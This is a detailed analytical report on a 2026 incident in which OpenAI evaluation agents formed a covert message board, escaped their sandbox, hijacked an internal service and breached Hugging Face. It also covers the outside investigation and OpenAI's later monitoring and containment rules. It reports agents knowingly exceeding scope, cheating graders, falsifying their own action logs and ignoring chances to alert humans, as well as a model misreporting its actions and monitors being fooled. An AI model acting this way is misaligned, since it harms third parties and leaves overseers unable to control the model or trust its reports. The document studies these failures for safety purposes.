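The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks" what the agents were doing. But OpenAI later said that some employees had noticed and that the tests had continued anyway.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no action |
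| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI paused several tests, rebuilt the service and resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

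The message board began during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, the agents had used information from the board to get online. OpenAI already knew by then that the paused model could leave its sandbox. Some of its staff were dealing with this behavior in that model while others were seeing it in models still in training.

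The on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. The responders had worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. ExploitGym assigns each agent a particular program to attack, and the internal service was not one of them, so a rule to stop any run that attacks something other than its target would have ended this one. OpenAI did not explain the decision, though the staff may have reasoned that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June, and they kept using them for more than a week.

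On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. On-call responders at the company had identified the board eight days earlier.

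The loss of that information probably affected the restart. Fixing the software flaw that agents had exploited would look like a solution to someone who didn't know that the agents were working together to find a way out and were therefore likely to look for another flaw. OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. By the end of 8 July they had a new message board.

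OpenAI had taken more care with the paused model, which it ran through a replay test before giving it back to employees. It has not described a similar check of the agents' behavior before it resumed the cybersecurity tests, even though those tests ran with fewer safeguards and far more agents.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of one of the machines that ran the service. A response after five and a half hours would be quick against many human intruders, but it gave these agents time for some of their most serious intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

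OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a reasonable excuse for late May, when a few odd notes might have looked harmless, but a weaker one for 27 June, when the responders had already found both the message board and the route into the network.

### The shutdown of IM1

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. The same day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and cut off the research sandboxes' outgoing connections. By 23 July, they had locked the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reported that all workloads involving the IM1 family were shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 and of models derived from it.

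This went much further than the spring pause because even researchers could no longer use the model. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints, the versions saved during training, into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

The shutdown also took longer than OpenAI's announcements suggested. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. A day later, its staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had still been in light use. A developer has to know where every copy of a model is running to stop it completely, and OpenAI was still finding this out ten days after the alert.

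Other models behaved this way too. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the internal service. OpenAI wrote that this model came from the same family as Astra but had gone through different later training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune (2026) that the attack involved "a combination of different models", of which the company had mentioned two. The technical report later attributed the Hugging Face intrusion itself to only IM1 and Sol. Locking up IM1 removed the main attacker but did not remove the tendency from OpenAI's other models.

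### Why the monitors did not cover the tests

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored models' chains of thought in many of its most important training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents ran without the standing instructions that steer models in OpenAI's products or the automated reviewer that checks risky actions there.

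OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters. It needs to know how well a model can hack to choose the safeguards for a release, and it cannot measure this if the model refuses to hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only watches does not change the score. A monitor designed for ordinary programming would have raised constant alarms during a hacking test, so OpenAI would have needed to adapt it to distinguish attacks on the assigned program from attacks on anything else. That seems feasible, since OpenAI's monitors were very effective at flagging what the agents had done when the company later ran them on records of the incident.

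The monitoring gap may have extended beyond the evaluations to training. The first message board appeared during training, and OpenAI has not said whether it was monitoring those runs. If it was, either the monitors missed the board or nobody acted on what they found. Otherwise, some of the runs that taught agents to cooperate without permission were also unmonitored.

OpenAI expects that its current monitoring would have given a warning more than a day before the breach, but this would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. It led responders to the message board, but the run continued. On 19 July, staff took less than six hours to start stopping the agents, so a day's notice would have been enough if staff had taken it seriously.

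The instructions and software from OpenAI's products would probably have helped too. In OpenAI's later tests, they could make such attacks over 100 times rarer. OpenAI did not name the model it tested, and it may not have been IM1, which staff locked away within days of discovering the breach. But at this scale, a small rate can still mean many incidents. If 5% of 20,000 agents attack something outside their task, that is 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction leaves 10. If one of those 10 can post its discovery where other agents will read it, the number may grow.

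### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up only 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cited an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked successfully through the assigned weakness. The agents still rarely gave up, and they were more likely to find and use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort. The paused model's persistence had a similar effect.

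Most of the agents in the attack had already worked out the right answer to their task by cheating. They had concluded from a published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they had.

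OpenAI concluded that the agents lacked a safe way to stop. Removing the impossible tasks would make this test safer, but ordinary work contains impossible tasks too, and an agent that responds to them by trying to get around its limits is dangerous there as well.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

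They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that it was out of scope, then wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators used AI to search about 1,300 records of agents' sessions and found no agent that had tried to alert a human, and only three to six that had considered it.

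Forlini criticized OpenAI for leaving the agents' original instructions out of its report. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of what was missing. They reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the assigned weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. Vague instructions are therefore a poor explanation for the cheating.

In about 7% of the session records, agents had falsified some of the entries about their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the records it gave the investigators, unless its monitors read a different log. The agents did not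 try to disguise their chains of thought, so a monitor that read those could still have found their plans.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI confined the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July onward. The agreed questions covered the agents' behavior, but not how it arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. The outside researchers therefore did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June or why the leaders did not know about the message board in July. Public information about those failures comes from OpenAI.

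OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could say publicly if they thought a removal had hidden something important. They stated that none had, except where they noted otherwise.

METR accepted no payment, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also worried that if they treated OpenAI harshly, other developers might not invite investigators after a serious incident. They acknowledged that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

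What the investigators found depended heavily on how much data OpenAI gave them. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and gave them about 80 session records. It later supplied about 200 more, but by OpenAI's calculation the combined set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified records only on the third visit, when OpenAI provided a nearly complete set. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but under its original plan the public report would have missed one of the most important findings for monitoring.

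The investigators also had no access to IM1 itself. They could read what its agents had done, but they couldn't test whether an agent with a solvable task would have joined the attack, or whether a clear instruction to stop would have worked. Restricting access to the model was a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments that could have distinguished between the possible causes. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping one copy in a fully isolated environment for investigators.

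Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents based on Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter a rogue AI, and wrote that the idea "came up short".

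That judgment is fair for this choice of model but too broad as a general conclusion. The investigators thought people working without AI could not have analyzed so much material in the available time. A model from another developer would be less likely to share Sol's faults. OpenAI might not want to show its models' private reasoning to a competitor, but it could avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

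### What the breach implies about the July safeguards

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it had intentionally run this test without the safeguards it announced on 20 July. The breach therefore doesn't show whether the new session monitor or user controls work as intended. It does show how much depended on where OpenAI used them. The company had added protections to employees' sessions with one persistent model while it tested another, in far greater numbers, without them.

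The July monitor sends its alarms to the user, but a test with tens of thousands of agents has no user following each one. To extend the monitor to such tests, OpenAI would have to send the alarms to someone else and give that person a rule for when to stop a run. The on-call responders on 27 June let the test continue, even though they may well have had no stake in it.

Even a monitor that reviews whole sessions could miss part of an attack like this one, because the steps were often spread across sessions. One agent could find a credential, a second confirm that it worked, and a third use it. But these agents wrote so openly about the attack that such a monitor would probably have caught many of them.

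The investigation also bears on the argument over whether the paused model forgot its instructions or put its goal first. Many of the agents in the breach knew the limits of their task and went past them, which is the problem Mowshowitz thought better memory would not fix. In some cases, though, memory did play a part. OpenAI described an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then forgot its objection after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Training a model to remember its user's instructions might have helped that agent, but it would have done little for the one that recognized the attack was out of scope and continued because its peers were doing it.

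The researchers interviewed in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. OpenAI's experience in early July supports the researchers' view, since the company closed every route its staff had found and the agents were online again within about two days.

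## OpenAI's stricter rules from August to November 2026

The July safeguards applied to employees' sessions with long-horizon models. By November, OpenAI also had rules for training and testing its most capable models, the kind of work in which the Hugging Face breach had begun. OpenAI started this change with a much larger pause than the one in the spring.

### The pause in training

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts large numbers of tasks, often by writing and running code, and the training makes behavior that scored well more likely. The model is therefore already acting as an agent on the company's computers before the developer has finished teaching it which limits to respect. IM1's agents started their first message board at this stage.

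Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. As OpenAI explained on 18 August, it soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which computing jobs, such as training runs or tests, could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, while researchers used smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards.

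Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text and does not act through tools. Even so, this pause delayed the company's next models, whereas the spring pause had only taken a useful tool away from employees. OpenAI wrote that its security work came at "great cost" but gave no figures.

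According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. That is partly true, since OpenAI had already added safeguards for the paused model, and its tests of an upcoming model, Astra, gave it another reason for caution. But several of the changes fix weaknesses that the agents had just used. For example, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services after agents had taken over one and exchanged messages through it.

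The new network controls also correct a mistake from early July, when staff closed the routes they knew about and the agents found others. OpenAI designed them so that an agent that compromises one workload or service cannot reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI was right to assume that an agent will sometimes find a flaw, because agents kept finding them that summer.

### How the August monitoring system works

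The new monitoring system starts inside the model. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next one. An activation classifier is a small program that recognizes patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a certain behavior, such as an attempt to steal data. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability of that behavior as

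p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is the list of activations, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labeled examples. The calculation costs very little because the model has already produced *h*. OpenAI did not disclose the design of its classifiers in August, but it runs them on every token the model generates.

If a classifier flags something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more and more computing power. They examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, lists the stages as a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

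OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. The percentage does not apply to the computing used to update the model's weights during training.

An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI would build the system in stages:

| Stage | Share of activity it examines | Cost of examining that activity, relative to generating it | Added cost |
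|---|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewing model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Investigating agent | 1% | 1,000% | 10% |
| Total | | | 16% |

If the investigating agent had to examine everything, monitoring would cost ten times as much as running the model. But with separate stages, each stage checks only what the previous one passes on. If the classifiers catch 90% of violations and the two later stages each catch 95% of those they receive, the system catches only about 81%. The classifiers therefore have to be sensitive, even if most of what they flag turns out to be harmless.

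The classifiers also have an advantage over a monitor that reads only text. The paused model and the agents in the breach wrote down their plans, but a later model may not. The classifiers might still detect its misbehavior from its activations, although a classifier trained on known kinds of misbehavior could miss a new kind. In October, OpenAI also discussed how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

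By then, OpenAI was testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It was also auditing current internal traffic, which it had not mentioned doing in July.

### Which work the system covers

From August, OpenAI required the system for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it also required the system for all other tool use, which would include an employee's ordinary coding session.

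The test that led to the breach falls within the new scope, because it was an evaluation with tools and some of the agents were based on Sol. A capability threshold is sensible, since a weaker model is less likely to break out of a sandbox and monitoring everything would be expensive. But a model becomes more capable during training, so a run could begin below Sol's level and end above it. OpenAI would have to keep measuring the model or monitor the run from the start.

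### The 30-minute rule

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule requires evidence of safety to keep a run going after an alert, so staff must pause the run if they are unsure. Earlier, OpenAI had restored staff access to the paused model largely because it had seen no serious failures. On 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs after an alert. If the new rule had covered that alert, they would have had to dismiss it or pause the runs about five hours earlier.

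The rule would also have put pressure on the on-call staff to stop the test on 27 June, when they let it continue. The agents' activity was real, so the staff could not have called the alarm false by saying that nothing had happened, but they might still have treated the activity as a normal part of a hacking test. The rule therefore works only if staff agree beforehand which boundaries are critical, even in a test where agents are told to attack something.

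OpenAI aims to alert the teams within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. This can add another half hour to the delay, so a pause could come about an hour after the system first detected the activity. The paused model took about that long to get out of its sandbox. Alerts could come much sooner, but OpenAI gave no typical times.

In the July arrangement, the alarm went to a user who might have a deadline. Safety and security staff have less reason to want a particular run to finish, although the research team may well want it to. OpenAI did not say what happens if the three teams disagree, or who can approve a restart after a pause under this rule.

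### Rewarding an agent for stopping

After the breach, OpenAI concluded that its agents had lacked a safe way to stop. The reward in reinforcement learning can cause this problem. Suppose a task is impossible, an agent that admits this receives a reward of *s*, and an agent that cheats receives 1 if the grader misses it and −*c* if the grader catches it. If the grader misses a fraction *q* of the cheating, the expected reward for cheating is

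q − (1 − q)c

If an agent gets no reward for admitting defeat and no penalty for cheating, cheating has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the grader misses any of it. With a reward of 0.2 for stopping and a penalty of 1 for getting caught, cheating is the better choice only if the grader misses more than 60% of it. But the developer can't simply raise the reward for stopping, because even at 0.2, an agent does better by giving up on a solvable task than by trying if its chance of success is below 20%.

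In August, OpenAI mainly improved its reward models, which score behavior during training, so that they detect and discourage unsafe actions in more kinds of tasks. It also trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and to stop exploiting weaknesses in graders, tools and oversight. OpenAI applied these methods at more stages of training than before.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported tests of whether Astra had learned this. In one, each session began just after an automated reviewer had refused an action during office work. The agent passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or tried to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. The paused model had bypassed a security scanner in a similar situation.

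Another test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the breach, and included fake targets outside the assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did. It still solved some of the tasks legitimately, which matters because an agent that gave up at once would also have left the fake targets alone.

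These results are much stronger than those OpenAI published for the paused model, which included no rates. But OpenAI modeled the ExploitGym test on a known incident, and Astra can tell when it is being evaluated, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

### What Astra's rating changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been restricting its research for about two weeks when tests of Astra gave it another reason to do so. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated all earlier models High at most. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff had said at the Black Hat security conference earlier that week that the company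 was slowing its testing while it upgraded security.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm that Astra could attack well-protected systems without human guidance, an ability required for a Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better than Sol on that too. In separate work led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

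Inside the company, OpenAI responded to the mere possibility of a Critical rating:

- It moved tests of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's tools and network access, and strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights.
- It paused Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.
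- It applied its strictest security level to Astra and to cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI let development of Astra continue where the new controls were in place. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule took effect. On 7 August, the company had only been unable to rule out a Critical rating, and when it confirmed the rating in September, it already considered its safeguards sufficient. A less careful developer could use the same wording to keep training for weeks while it gathered evidence. OpenAI restricted the model before it was sure of the rating, as it had in February when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution.

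OpenAI had held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. On 18 August it wrote that it would use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run it had halted on 28 August, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. In September it said that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not publish the results of the smaller runs or say who approved the restart.

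OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the rating. OpenAI gave customers a version of its internal misalignment monitor. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In customers' own software that runs Astra through OpenAI's API, the monitor stops the task instead. So OpenAI kept the July arrangement, in which the user judges the alarm, in its products after giving its own staff a stricter rule for the most serious cases.

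### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence about the risks of an activity, which is familiar to regulators of nuclear power and aviation.

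A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this run will not harm anyone outside the lab", into smaller claims that people can check. OpenAI did not write one before it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, as far as anyone outside the company knows. A simple version might have looked like this:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What OpenAI had on 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot get back online | Determined attempts by testers to break out by any route | Repairs to the flaws that staff had found |
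| Staff will notice if the agents try | A monitor that had caught recorded attempts | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests |
| Someone will stop the run in time | A named person, a rule for stopping and a successful drill | On-call staff who had let the run continue on 27 June |

None of the evidence in the last column supports the claim it is listed for. Anyone filling in the table honestly would have seen this before the agents came back online.

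But a safety case depends on the judgment of the people who review it. The researchers who write one usually want the run to go ahead, and they may miss dangers. OpenAI accepted that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and unexpected abilities emerge as models improve. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

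The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a run, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The guidelines on investigations would address another weakness in OpenAI's handling of the breach, since the people who decided on the July restart did not know about the first message board. Requiring someone to explain the last incident before any run continues would make such a gap harder to overlook.

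### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In a related decision on the same day, 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

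Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions. Cross wrote that the model had acted without users' permission and had failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

An unauthorized action combined with a false report of it is worse than either fault alone. A user who gets an honest report of an unauthorized action can undo it or restrict the agent. If the report is false, the user has to find the action in the log, and few users will read the log of a session that seems to have gone well. OpenAI's July safeguards relied on users' judgment, and a model that misreports its actions deprives users of much of the information they need.

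The paused model had also exceeded its authority, but OpenAI treated the two cases differently. Its tests missed the paused model's behavior, which it discovered only when employees used the model. It found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in tests before release, which suggests that its tests for such behavior had improved since the spring. OpenAI could also compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the model it was supposed to replace. The new model did worse, and OpenAI could keep offering the older one.

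The outcome was also stricter. OpenAI retrained the paused model and returned it to limited use within weeks, but it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A public release justifies a stricter standard because far more people would depend on the model. But a company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Davis (2026), summarizing the Journal's report, wrote that OpenAI would investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research. A base model is the version before a developer trains it to behave in a particular way, so OpenAI could keep the most expensive part of its work and redo the training that had gone wrong.

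That is similar to Mowshowitz's suggestion in July that frequent failures might justify discarding a training run. By September, OpenAI was willing to give up a finished model over such failures.

On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Within four weeks, a more capable successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had done worse at staying within its scope. Progress on alignment can therefore be lost from one version to the next, so a developer has to test each new version from the beginning instead of assuming that it will behave as well as the last.

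### Training without the internet

OpenAI went further in October. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company would no longer let frontier models go online during training, after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the "offline world" the company was building for training and evaluation. OpenAI explained that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, so they need stronger containment than the models customers use.

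An offline environment has to supply what an agent would otherwise download. A programming task may need a software library, its documentation and examples of how to use it, and the developer must provide copies of all of them. The first message board began with a missing file. If an offline environment is incomplete, agents may be unable to finish their task without getting out, which gives them a reason to try.

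OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is much better for a developer to learn of such flaws from a controlled test than from a training run. The results confirmed that no single barrier was reliable, even after three months of security work. OpenAI responded by adding several layers of isolation, and resumed frontier training with the stronger defenses.

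Offline training is less realistic. A model trained only offline may first get access to the open internet when employees start to use it, and it could behave there in ways the developer did not expect. The stricter the containment during training, the more carefully the developer needs to test and monitor the model at the start of internal deployment.

### The rules in November

On 18 November, OpenAI brought these measures together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behavior. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to and discloses incidents.

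OpenAI's account of its safeguards thus covers internal deployment separately, whereas the Preparedness Framework had covered it mainly in a few clauses about severe harm.

According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, the article says OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

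The automatic stop is probably the more valuable of the two. A blocked connection in an ordinary sandbox is often harmless, but a successful connection from an environment that is supposed to be offline always means something has failed. A developer can therefore let software respond immediately, without waiting for three teams to discuss it.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction to stop. Under the August rule, up to an hour could pass before that instruction, so the stop would account for only about 1% of the longest delay. A fast stop also works only on jobs the company knows about, and OpenAI was still discovering a version of IM1 in use ten days after the alert that uncovered the breach.

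It is also unclear where these requirements fit in OpenAI's formal rules. In August the company promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment. The existing framework names the bodies that recommend, decide and review. OpenAI's August announcement names the teams that should pause a run, but not anyone who can grant an exception. If the revised framework specified who can do so, the 30-minute rule would be harder to set aside for a valuable run.

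The following table compares what OpenAI announced in July with the rules it had added by November:

| | July safeguards | Rules announced from August to November |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Employees' sessions with long-horizon models | RL training and evaluations with tools for models at Sol's level or above, and all use of Astra with tools; separate measures for research, internal use and release |
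| Who receives alarms | The user | The safety, security and research teams, if a violation of a critical security boundary is likely |
| Who can stop work | The monitor pauses a session, and the user can leave it stopped | The three teams, who should pause the activity unless they can dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes; software, if a model in training reaches the internet |
| Who can restart work | The user, for a single session; OpenAI did not say who approved the model's return | OpenAI decided case by case which research workloads could resume after the breach, but did not name who approves a restart under the 30-minute rule |
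| Evidence needed | A replay test in which OpenAI rated every miss as low-severity, with no published pass mark | Compliance with the new security requirements before paused work resumes; under the September guidelines, structured safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues |

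## How other developers and the law treat internal use

Anthropic, Google and Meta also let unreleased agents work inside their own systems, and OpenAI's agents were not the only ones that broke their limits in 2026. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, not model by model, for 16 February to 16 March. It published the results in May, the month the paused model leaked its speedrun result.

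### What METR found inside four companies

METR examined whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which they would need to stay hidden.

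METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. On the hardest tests, 16% of the successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. An agent trying only to finish its task may have a reason to leave its sandbox, but little reason to keep running afterward.

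A misaligned model's opportunity to act depended on monitoring, which varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hardest thinking in writing, which monitors can read, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

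METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face breach partly tested this assessment. It was not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents, but nobody had given the agents permission to work together. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face found and ended the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Inside OpenAI's network, the company's limited responses in late June and early July did not keep the agents under control, and staff stopped the test only after the alert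 on 19 July. The agents stayed active for weeks mainly because nobody made a determined effort to shut them down, so the breach did not really test METR's conclusion that such an effort would succeed.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described 44 incidents METR had documented, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempted cover-ups. METR collected them from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits) and deceptiveness. The paused model's pull request would probably rank high for overreach but low for deceptiveness, because the model posted its work publicly and without disguise. The total doesn't show how common such behavior is, because METR did not draw the incidents from a known number of sessions.

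People probably never looked at much of what the agents did. The agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions. Google reported that its staff used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". At that volume, companies have to rely on automated monitors or on whatever employees choose to check.

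The companies had a good deal of influence over the report. Any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out, and each could remove unpublished information about itself. METR acknowledged that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important to its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". These pressures all push toward leniency, so METR's warning that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible than the same warning from a critic with nothing to lose, while its reassurance about large ones deserves a little more caution.

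### How the companies handled their own incidents

In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed incidents in which, according to Mission Local, their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems. By August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* was referring to incidents at every major AI lab but described only those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

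Anthropic accidentally gave its models internet access during a phase of testing when they were not supposed to have it, so they did not technically escape from a sandbox. This is a more ordinary mistake than the software flaws OpenAI's agents exploited, but Anthropic's models still entered someone else's systems.

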